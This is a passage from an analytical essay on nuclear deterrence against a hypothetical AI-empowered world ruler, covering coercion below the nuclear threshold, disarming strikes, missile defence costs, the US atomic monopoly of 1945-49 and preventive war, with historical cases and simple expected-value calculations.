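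None of these studies includes a state that was trying to rule the world. Sechser and Fuhrmann say nuclear blackmail fails partly because the states making demands rarely have much at stake, usually have enough conventional forces to do without nuclear weapons, and would face an international backlash if they used them. A ruler who controlled all but one province of the world would have a great deal at stake, and few others would be left to object. Its threats might be more believable than the historical ones, though it would probably still have enough conventional forces to do without nuclear weapons.

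### Attacks and sanctions that stayed below the threshold

The war in Ukraine shows some of what a nuclear state will tolerate without using nuclear weapons. On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within weeks they held about 1,000 square kilometres, the first foreign occupation of Russian land since the Second World War. Published Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in danger. Russia fought back with conventional forces, later joined by North Korean soldiers, and by the end of April 2025 it had recovered nearly all the territory.

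Ukraine's incursion into Kursk shows that nuclear threats can fail to stop a limited attack, though it is often taken as proof that they are empty. The Ukrainians held some villages and one small town, and they had no prospect of reaching Moscow. Russia could also expect to drive them out with conventional forces. But its nuclear weapons clearly restrained a stronger opponent, the United States. President Biden refused to send American troops to Ukraine because, he said, a direct fight between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War. In November 2024 Putin loosened Russia's nuclear doctrine to allow a nuclear response to conventional attacks that critically threaten the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Ukraine nevertheless attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia in June 2025, using drones it had smuggled into the country.

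India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked nine sites it described as militant camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistani officials signalled that the body in charge of nuclear weapons would meet, then said no meeting was planned. The two governments agreed a ceasefire the same day.

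Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and India struck anyway. But India sent no ground troops across the border, and the strikes were a punishment that Pakistan could survive. India wanted Pakistan to stop helping militants but had no reliable way to check whether it would. The case is close to the ruler's demand to stop a war abroad, and it shows that a nuclear-armed state may be punished despite its deterrent and still not obey.

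Sanctions on Russia had a similar result. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from international payments and restricted exports of advanced technology. Putin cited the sanctions when he raised the readiness of his nuclear forces that February, but the governments still added more. In 2024 they agreed to use the profits earned on the frozen money to repay a $50 billion loan to Ukraine. This may be the closest anyone has come to taxing a large nuclear power against its will. The governments could collect the profits without Russia's help because most of the money was in Belgium.

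The sanctions did not get Russia out of Ukraine. Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 and grew in the next two years, partly because China and India bought oil that Europe no longer wanted. Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". A singleton would have an advantage over Western governments, because a nearly unified world would have no outside powers like China or India to buy the province's oil. But a complete embargo could also be far more dangerous. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan's leaders chose war over a slow loss of strength.

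These cases fit the stability–instability paradox. If two states both have secure arsenals, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war over something small, so each may feel freer to fight a small war. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, derived this effect from a simple model and tested it on a new data set of nuclear capabilities. Several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. This is compatible with Beardsley and Asal's finding that opponents of nuclear states show restraint, because nuclear weapons may discourage attacks in general and still leave nuclear states freer to make limited attacks on each other when their arsenals are more secure.

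Because of this paradox, a secure arsenal strengthens the province against the demands at the top of the table but may weaken it against those at the bottom. Hiding the province's warheads on a submarine would protect them from a disarming strike, but it would also remove the pressure to use them early. The ruler could then raid a border post with less fear that the province would panic and fire.

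### Going round the threat

A patient ruler could try to split a large demand into many small ones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this "salami-slicing" and imagines the United States using a lead in AI to push for Taiwan's independence from China. The United States would build overwhelming conventional forces step by step and use propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that they could not win a war over Taiwan. Deniable, automated attacks on Chinese industry and military research would widen the American lead.

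Splitting a large demand into smaller ones does not automatically help the ruler, because it divides the gain as well as the risk. Suppose complete submission is worth 100 to the ruler, retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, and demanding everything at once carries a 20 per cent risk of retaliation. The expected loss is 200, which exceeds the gain, so the ruler holds back. If the ruler instead makes twenty demands, each worth 5 and carrying a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss from each is 10, so none is worth making.

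Splitting a demand into small steps works only if the risk of war falls faster than the value of what is demanded. This is often plausible, because leaders who would start a nuclear war to save their capital would be less than a twentieth as likely to start one to save a fishing ground. If each step carries a 0.3 per cent risk of war, the expected loss is 3, which is less than the step is worth. Over twenty steps the ruler runs a total risk of about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for demanding everything at once. China took small steps of this kind when it built artificial islands on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and no one thought any single step was worth a war.

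The province's best defence is to make a small step look like a large one. It might put soldiers on the fishing ground, so that the ruler would have to kill them to take it, much as the United States kept a small garrison in West Berlin. It might also announce that it regards the first step as the beginning of the province's abolition. If the ruler has openly planned twenty steps, this claim is true, and the province should count the loss of all twenty when it decides how hard to resist the first.

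A ruler can also leave the holder's territory alone and fight over other countries. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider a country that is first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It could not safely invade rivals whose nuclear weapons still worked, but it could use its superior conventional forces to win proxy wars, in which at least one great power fights through or against smaller countries. They point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike.

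Goldstein and Salib expect such a lead to increase war without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. They think an America that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory but would lose the power to police the globe. For example, it probably could not make a believable nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. By the same reasoning, the province's warheads could protect its own territory while the ruler defeated its allies one by one.

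Their claim that the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win proxy wars is more doubtful. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost to both North Vietnam and the Taliban despite its unquestionable technological superiority. A much more capable AI might change this by finding guerrillas or governing occupied towns more competently, but it would still face Schelling's problem of needing cooperation from unwilling people.

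The slowest way to get around a nuclear deterrent is to outgrow the economy of the country that holds it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their territory with factories that build more factories, while Russia has almost no AI industry of its own. Russia's oil and trade would matter less and less, until nuclear weapons were its only source of influence. The essay predicts that smaller nuclear powers would become vassals even sooner because they depend more on imports. As a precedent, it cites the Soviet Union, which an expensive arms race helped bring down without a military defeat.

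Growth can change the balance quickly. If two economies start equal, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the first will be about 44 times larger after fifty years. The slower country would still have its warheads, but little that the faster one needed. The damage D might also shrink as a share of the ruler's wealth, provided the new factories were spread beyond the ten cities the province could hit.

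Wealth alone does not make other countries obey, however. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but can rarely make it do things it cares about refusing. Much of the reason is that a rich neighbour has leverage only over a country that depends on it for goods or loans. The Soviet collapse did not put any outside power in charge of Moscow either. The new Russian government inherited most of the warheads, and the United States has had to treat it as a nuclear power ever since.

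### Not knowing which step is too far

All these methods rely on staying below a threshold that nobody knows. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises this objection to its own proposal, noting that it is very difficult to predict when a demand stops being "sub-nuclear". Even the leaders may not know. Before August 2024, probably few people in Moscow had decided how they would respond to losing a small town in Kursk. A published doctrine that refers to a "critical threat" leaves that decision to whoever is in power at the time.

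Peaceful measures can cross the threshold too. After the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the 1960 treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system between the two countries. Pakistan, whose farms depend on those rivers, said it would regard any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The harm from losing water would build up over years, with no obvious point at which leaders in either country could tell that the danger had become too great.

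Moving slowly and watching the response gives a ruler only limited evidence of where the threshold lies. If each step carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation, the ruler would have about a 12 per cent chance of taking twenty steps without retaliation, and might then wrongly conclude that the province was bluffing. The early steps are also the smallest, so the response to them is a poor guide to the response to later ones. After taking the province's fishing grounds, allies and export markets, the ruler would still have to demand its warheads, and by then the province would have little left to lose by refusing.

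## Whether a ruler can disarm the holders

A ruler that expects the province to refuse could instead try to remove its ability to retaliate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani lists three ways to do this. The ruler could find and destroy every weapon before anyone fires it, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or it could shoot down whatever the province launches. A real attack would probably combine these methods, so a missile shield would have to stop only the few missiles that survived.

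No nuclear power has tried to disarm another. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle has been cost, not physics, and that a state with a large lead in AI might overcome it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think holders could probably keep enough of their weapons safe.

### Destroying the weapons

Silos and air bases are easy to find because they stay in one place. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out how the United States might destroy Russia's arsenal in a surprise attack. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, they calculated that the attack would need 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. That is nearly twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START later allowed each side.

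Their plan relied on speed. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, but a submarine near the coast can hit even inland targets in about 10. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and decide what to do. Russia has since rebuilt its radars and satellites, but Pimpale thinks the warning would still come too late.

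A holder can prepare to fire its silo missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, a policy called launch on warning. This makes the silos harder to disarm and a false alarm more dangerous. In 1980 someone telephoned President Carter's national security adviser in the middle of the night to report hundreds of incoming missiles. The adviser was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a second call that the report was a mistake.

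Lieber and Press found in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion. Pimpale estimates that further improvements could cut the deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, because very small warheads would produce little fallout. Fewer deaths would matter to a ruler that wanted to govern the province afterwards, and might make the ruler more willing to attack.

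Missiles on trucks are harder to hit because crews hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. AI seems well suited to finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software trained on photographs from military parades could search them much faster.

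Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a truck may move after it is found and before a weapon arrives. If the truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes 30 minutes, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any truck within 5 kilometres, the ruler needs at least 36 warheads to be sure of hitting this one. If the weapon takes only ten minutes, the ruler needs at least four. Roads and mountains would reduce these numbers, and a drone that kept following the truck would reduce them further.

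Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack would catch most of them there. Pimpale thinks the attacker would have to search only for a handful of submarines at sea. But a ruler that first demanded the weapons and attacked after a refusal would lose this advantage, because the province would probably have sent its launchers out already.

Submarines at sea are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks radar almost completely and that a submarine's sound gets distorted and lost in ocean noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A ruler might have to search tens of millions of square miles and locate every submarine at the same moment.

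AI might help find submarines by combining weak signals, such as sonar recordings, the small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite images of faint surface wakes. Pimpale imagines large fleets of radar satellites that look for wakes, and laser satellites that could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would see a submarine only from time to time, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

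Horowitz doubts that drones could do this reliably, because they are small, have limited power, and would have to stay quiet and communicate through water. A holder can also counter them cheaply by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or by keeping its submarines close to home, where its own forces can hunt the drones. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

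There is some precedent for tracking an enemy's submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was often good at tracking Soviet ones, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale says that in the 1980s the Americans could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy says they could never have carried out a splendid first strike. Both may be right, because one missed submarine could ruin the attack. A province with a single port would find it even harder to hide its submarines than the Soviet Union did, since the ruler's navy could wait outside the harbour.

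### Stopping the order to fire

The ruler could try to stop anyone from ordering the crews to use their weapons, instead of finding every weapon. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some are in bunkers too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy, and others are on aircraft that are hard to track over long distances. A small province would have fewer systems, but it would also need to reach fewer crews.

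Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help a ruler disarm the holders. A ruler might blind the early-warning system or delay an order. Goldstein and Salib are more sceptical about attacks on the weapons themselves, because the weapons are not connected to a network and can run on 1950s-style technology. But they accept that a hacker might get into the systems that transmit launch orders.

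The attacker also can't test its software on the real network, because the holder might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of an attack. It would have to test on a model built from incomplete intelligence, and the real network might behave differently. Even an intrusion that worked last month might fail after a routine update.

A successful cyberattack might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a strike on the leadership could prevent decisions for a few minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to hunt for surviving launchers. The extra time would help a lot against launchers on trucks, but less against a submarine whose captain already had orders for what to do if the leadership were hit.

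A holder that feared losing its leaders could let local commanders fire without them, or automate part of the decision to fire. Pimpale says even the Soviet Perimeter system only passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, although Winter-Levy describes it as automatic. Delegation makes the leaders a less useful target, but each commander who can fire alone may do so by mistake.

### Intercepting the missiles

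A missile shield has to intercept whatever missiles survive. The existing American shield has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. With four fired at each incoming warhead, the shield could engage 11 warheads. If the interceptors fail independently, four would stop a given warhead with a probability of about 96 per cent, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 got through.

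These interceptors hit warheads in space, where a light decoy travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so the operators may have to shoot at both. Adding decoys usually costs an attacker less than adding interceptors costs the defender. The attacker can also hide what the decoys look like during tests, so that the defender's software cannot learn to recognise them.

A shield could avoid the decoys by hitting the rocket during its first three to five minutes of flight, before it releases them. The rocket is then slow, bright and easy to track, but the interceptor has to be close by. That is why President Trump's proposed missile shield, Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. But these interceptors would keep circling the Earth, so most would be too far away when a missile took off.

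The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that this would buy 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. The satellites would need replacing about every five years.

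That is 780 satellites in orbit for every missile they could engage. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a higher estimate from an American Physical Society panel, at least 1,600 interceptors for each of the newest missiles. A holder could overwhelm such a system by firing many missiles from one place. It could also attack the satellites passing overhead just before launch. *Pentagon Accuses China of Testing Space Weapon* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the Pentagon accused China in December 2026 of testing a weapon in orbit, and that an unnamed source said the weapon could attack satellites. China has not confirmed the test.

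CBO judged that the version of the shield it costed could fully engage a North Korean attack but that Russia or China could overwhelm it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US budget watchdog estimates Golden Dome will cost $1.2 trillion*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion and says that CBO's estimate is not for the system he is building. The Pentagon has published too little about its design for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

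Golden Dome's immediate aims are more modest than those in Trump's order. The stage due by 2028 is meant to deter an attack on American leaders or a limited strike by a state such as North Korea, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. A second stage, planned for 2035, relies on technology that isn't ready. In April 2026 the Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype interceptors. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports that it has since dropped several, including SpaceX, from parts of that competition, and that Guetlein has said he will abandon the space interceptors if they cost too much.

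Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Republican-led committee cut the $17 billion request in a draft spending bill in November 2026. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with the previous year's money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project altogether in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

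A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver the weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. A province could hide a warhead in a ship or smuggle one into the ruler's capital years before a crisis. It could also release a contagious disease, which interceptors cannot stop.

### How many warheads would arrive

The combined effect of an attack and a shield is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a holder has 600 warheads, about as many as China. Each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving the ruler's attack, and each survivor has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the shield. On average, 30 warheads survive and three arrive. If every warhead's fate is independent, the chance that none arrives is:

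**(1 − 0.05 × 0.10)^600 ≈ 5 per cent**

Even after destroying 95 per cent of the arsenal and stopping 90 per cent of what remained, the ruler would still have a 95 per cent chance of being hit. With the same shield, it could leave only 0.1 warheads on average if it wanted 99 per cent assurance of not being hit, a level the Joint Chiefs thought inadequate in 1946.

The result depends heavily on the size of the arsenal. The table keeps the same two percentages and changes only the number of warheads.

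| Warheads before the attack | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 60 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 225 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 600 | 3 | 5% |
| 4,400 | 22 | Less than one in a billion |

The larger totals, apart from the 600 already used for China, match the estimated stockpiles of North Korea, Britain and Russia. In reality, the percentages would differ between countries. A British submarine on patrol might have well over a 5 per cent chance of surviving, while a North Korean missile in a known tunnel might have less than that.

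For the province with ten warheads, each able to do 100 units of damage, the expected damage is 0.05 × 100, or 5. A ruler that valued disarmament at more than 5 would gain on average by attacking, if it ignored the harm its own weapons did. If the province had 600 such warheads, the expected damage would be 300.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Suppose the 600 warheads are split evenly among six submarines, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving. An average of three warheads still arrive, but there is now a 74 per cent chance that the ruler destroys all six submarines and none arrive. If it misses one, it should expect about ten hits. Putting many warheads in one place therefore makes it more likely that none arrive, but makes a failed strike much worse.

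The attack and the shield can also fail together, since the ruler might use the same satellites to find trucks and to guide interceptors. Suppose the province has a one in 20 chance of blinding the satellites, and that if it does, half its warheads survive the attack and 80 per cent of those get past the shield. Then 240 would arrive. If the satellites work, only about one arrives on average. A warhead's overall chance of surviving the attack can still be 5 per cent, and the shield's overall failure rate can still be 10 per cent. But the average number of arrivals rises from three to about 13, and the chance that none arrives rises from 5 to 35 per cent.

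A ruler that looked only at its chance of complete success would welcome this connection, while one that multiplied damage by probability would fear it. Neither could measure the one in 20 chance in advance, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine and launcher. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt the claim, and to act on it he would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

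How much certainty a ruler needs depends partly on what it counts as success. On the view that Winter-Levy associates with mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons achieves little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Their approach reduces D in the inequality V > p × D without having to eliminate it. That helps the ruler only if V is large enough to justify the cities it would still lose, which is hard to imagine when a tax is at stake but easier when the stake is permanent control of the world.

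### Whether AI could make disarming cheaper

Pimpale's case for the ruler starts from the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a holder can build a missile for $1 million and the ruler needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, the ratio is ten to one against the ruler, and the holder can defeat any shield by building more missiles. But if AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ruler could stop each missile for a tenth of its price.

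Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. Much of the cost of a rocket or satellite is the work of engineers, lawyers and managers. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Only the leading state would get the full savings, so its rivals would keep paying the old prices.

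The financial figures Pimpale gives for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest smaller savings. Research and administration account for about half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, the companies would also have to save between two-thirds and four-fifths of what they spend making and launching the hardware. That spending covers testing and quality control, which AI might do, but also metal, fuel and welders.

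The ratio also depends on how many interceptors the ruler needs for each missile. CBO's 7,800 satellites would cost $22 million each, or about $17 billion for every missile they could engage. A tenfold fall in price would reduce this to $1.7 billion, still far more than a missile costs. The price would have to fall about a hundredfold before the ruler spent close to what a holder spends on expensive modern missiles.

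Pimpale replies that the shield would only have to stop the weapons that survive a first strike. But the most likely survivor is a submarine, and a Russian submarine can fire its 16 missiles from the same patch of sea. CBO's constellation could engage only ten at once. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, which by the same ratio could engage nearly 130. The first set would cost $2.2 trillion at today's estimated price. If AI cut that price a hundredfold, the set would cost $22 billion, which a large state could easily afford.

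A holder can make itself harder to disarm without matching the ruler's technology. It can cover roads with netting, build false launchers and drive the real ones faster. AI could also improve decoys. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives the hypothetical examples of underwater drones that imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine, and fake images inserted into an enemy's satellite feed. It cites past wars, and the decoys now common in Ukraine, as evidence that methods of hiding improve along with methods of finding.

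Pimpale thinks a holder that simply built more weapons would eventually lose because of the cost-exchange ratio. Sabotaging the ruler's AI projects might help if the holder acted early enough. A treaty could limit satellites and interceptors, but the leading state would have little reason to give up its advantage. His argument is stronger against a holder that can only add more of its existing weapons than against one that keeps changing where it puts them and how it delivers them.

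### Why the speed of the lead matters

A ruler that could eventually win this competition would still need time to build its satellites and drones. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the holders' weapons are vulnerable for a period.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates this with an imaginary Cold War in which the United States had fully developed long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The Americans would have been tempted to attack before the Soviets could spread out their weapons, and the Soviets to attack first. In reality, missiles improved slowly enough for both sides to protect their forces.

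Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to go from a sufficient lead in AI to a working system. China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to the Pentagon's estimates. With the survival rates used above, growth from 200 to 600 reduces the chance of a clean disarming strike from 37 to 5 per cent. A holder that started early could therefore make itself much harder to disarm in five years, but it could do much less if it noticed the danger only in the last six months.

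Whether a holder notices depends on what the ruler is building. Everyone can see thousands of new satellites, but outsiders may not know that a ruler has become much better at interpreting the pictures it already collects, because an advance in software leaves no comparable physical evidence. The Modern War Institute essay points out that the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test because weather aircraft caught radioactive dust in their filters.

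Even after a sudden breakthrough, the ruler's forces would have to test the system, change their plans and coordinate thousands of steps before attacking, all without alarming the holder. Winter-Levy thinks these political and institutional delays would last longer than many of the technical ones. A machine ruler might avoid some of the institutional delays, but it would still have to manufacture interceptors and put them in orbit.

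Secrecy creates another problem for a ruler that wants obedience. If the province doesn't know that its weapons have become vulnerable, it has no reason to give in, and the ruler gains nothing unless it attacks. If the ruler reveals its advantage, the province might surrender, as Pimpale suggests, but it might also hide a few warheads. The ruler would do best to wait until the province no longer had time to protect its weapons, but a frightened province would then have the most reason to fire first.

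Delay would help some holders more than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it won the race to build artificial general intelligence, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its weapons. Russia has almost no such industry, so each year of delay would help it less, though its arsenal is much larger than China's. The smaller nuclear powers have neither a strong AI industry nor a large arsenal. The province with ten warheads is in the weakest position unless another power helps it.

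A ruler's search for the weapons can also make them more dangerous before they are disabled. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait for people to check a warning, while a state that thinks it might lose all its weapons in ten minutes has more reason to automate its warning system, prepare to launch at the first alarm or let junior officers decide. Horowitz admits that there is little evidence yet, because states have only begun to add modern AI to their nuclear forces.

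If he is right, the ruler's drones and satellites could raise the risk of retaliation in every dispute with the province, including small ones in which nobody planned to seize or destroy its warheads.

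## Whether a ruler can keep a monopoly of the weapons

A ruler could avoid having to hunt for hidden warheads by acting before anyone else had any. It would need no missile shield against an unarmed province, and afterwards it could inspect every mine and laboratory to make sure that nobody armed later. The premise that holders will keep enough weapons to do great damage would be false, because nobody else would have any. But rivals who expected this would have their own reason to act first.

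### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States had the world's only atomic weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. American officials first considered giving up this monopoly under certain conditions. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. A government that wanted a bomb would have had to seize a plant openly, which would have given other governments time to respond. The report proposed no system for punishing violations.

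Baruch added penalties for violations to the American plan, and no country could veto them. Craig points out that American officials knew the Soviet Union had begun an atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew. If Stalin had accepted the plan, the Security Council could have acted against his country at once, and he would have had no veto to stop it. Craig thinks Truman had already given up on international control after learning of Soviet atomic spying, and wanted to avoid the blame for its failure. The Soviet counter-proposal asked the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left inspection for later. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on the American plan at the end of 1946.

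The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the Americans to use their atomic monopoly before it ended. He had argued in *Power* (1938) that order between nations would probably begin with the despotism of one of them and become milder later. *Russell's leviathan*, by Lippincott, compares this reasoning with that of Hobbes and collects Russell's statements about the bomb. In a letter of 1 September 1945, Russell wrote that the only thing that could save the world was for the United States to make war on Russia within two years and "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb", though he added that he would not dream of advocating it.

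Four weeks later he wrote in the weekly *Forward* that the Americans could insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among close allies, if necessary by fighting one or two short wars. By December 1947 he was proposing that a powerful alliance invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and go to war if it refused. He was inclined to think the Soviet leaders would give in.

Russell expected a war to be more destructive as he lost confidence in American military strength. At first he thought that bombing a few cities such as Moscow and Leningrad would be enough. According to Lippincott, he later expected a war across most of Europe that might kill 500 million people, nearly the continent's whole population. He still thought it worth fighting if the Soviet Union would not give up the bomb. In the inequality V > p × D, he set V for a lasting world government so high that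 almost no damage could outweigh it. He later denied having advocated preventive war, but conceded in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Some Americans held similar views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. By 1950 the Soviet Union had already tested its bomb. Von Neumann is remembered for saying that year that if people proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Truman's navy secretary also called publicly for a war to compel peace that year, and the administration disowned him.

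### Why the United States held back

For most of the period the Americans had few bombs. They had about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In April 1947 Lilienthal, by then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that none of the bombs was ready for use.

More bombs might not have been enough. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave the Soviet army unable to advance quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have retaliated by occupying America's allies, so the damage D was far from zero even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons.

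Moral and political objections also mattered, though it's hard to say how much. NSC-68, a secret policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, and the Americans still did not attack. A shortage of bombs cannot explain that, which is some evidence that the objections mattered, although fear of the Soviet army and of the few Soviet bombs might also explain it.

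American leaders also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested a bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that they would most likely have one in mid-1953. A ruler that expects its monopoly to last four more years has little reason to start a war immediately.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons brought little obedience while it lasted. In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, and Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of threatening to destroy Moscow. Stalin presumably thought it unlikely that the Americans would start an atomic war over a blockade. A ruler with the only nuclear weapons would still have to persuade others that it would use them. It would also need inspectors or troops on the ground to keep others from building their own.

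### The commitment problem

The province would feel safer without weapons if it could trust the ruler to leave it alone. The ruler can promise to, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once the province is defenceless. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made it a standard explanation of why states fight when both would do better to bargain. The province therefore wants weapons, and the ruler, knowing this, wants to strike before they are ready.

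Suppose the ruler could enforce demands worth 30 on an unarmed province over the next ten years, and none on an armed one. The ruler would lose 10 in a preventive strike, leaving it with 20. It would do better to settle for 22 without a fight, and the province would rather give up 22 than be bombed and lose 30. But after taking the 22, the ruler could demand the other 8.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the outcome depends on whether the ruler can reliably detect a weapons programme. If it is sure to notice one, it will strike, accepting a loss of 10 to prevent a loss of 30. The province knows this and doesn't start a programme, so there is no war. If the ruler can't be sure, it should strike whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above one in three, because a one-in-three chance of losing 30 is an expected loss of 10. It may then attack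 a province that has no programme, and a province that expects this gains little by staying unarmed.

*Nuclear Politics* (2016) explains which states get the bomb by how much an enemy would lose in a preventive attack on them. A weak state with a dangerous enemy and no strong ally may want nuclear weapons most, but its enemy can attack with few losses before it has them. Stronger states can inflict enough losses to deter such an attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but it let China test a bomb in 1964. North Korea was much weaker, but it could respond to an attack by shelling Seoul.

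A strike is also worth less if the province can rebuild. In the example, the ruler gains 3 for each year that the province stays unarmed and loses 10 by striking. A strike that delays the programme by two years gains only 6, so it is not worth making. A five-year delay gains 15, which justifies the strike, but the ruler may have to strike again when the delay ends, against a province that has learned to hide its work better.

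### Iraq and Iran

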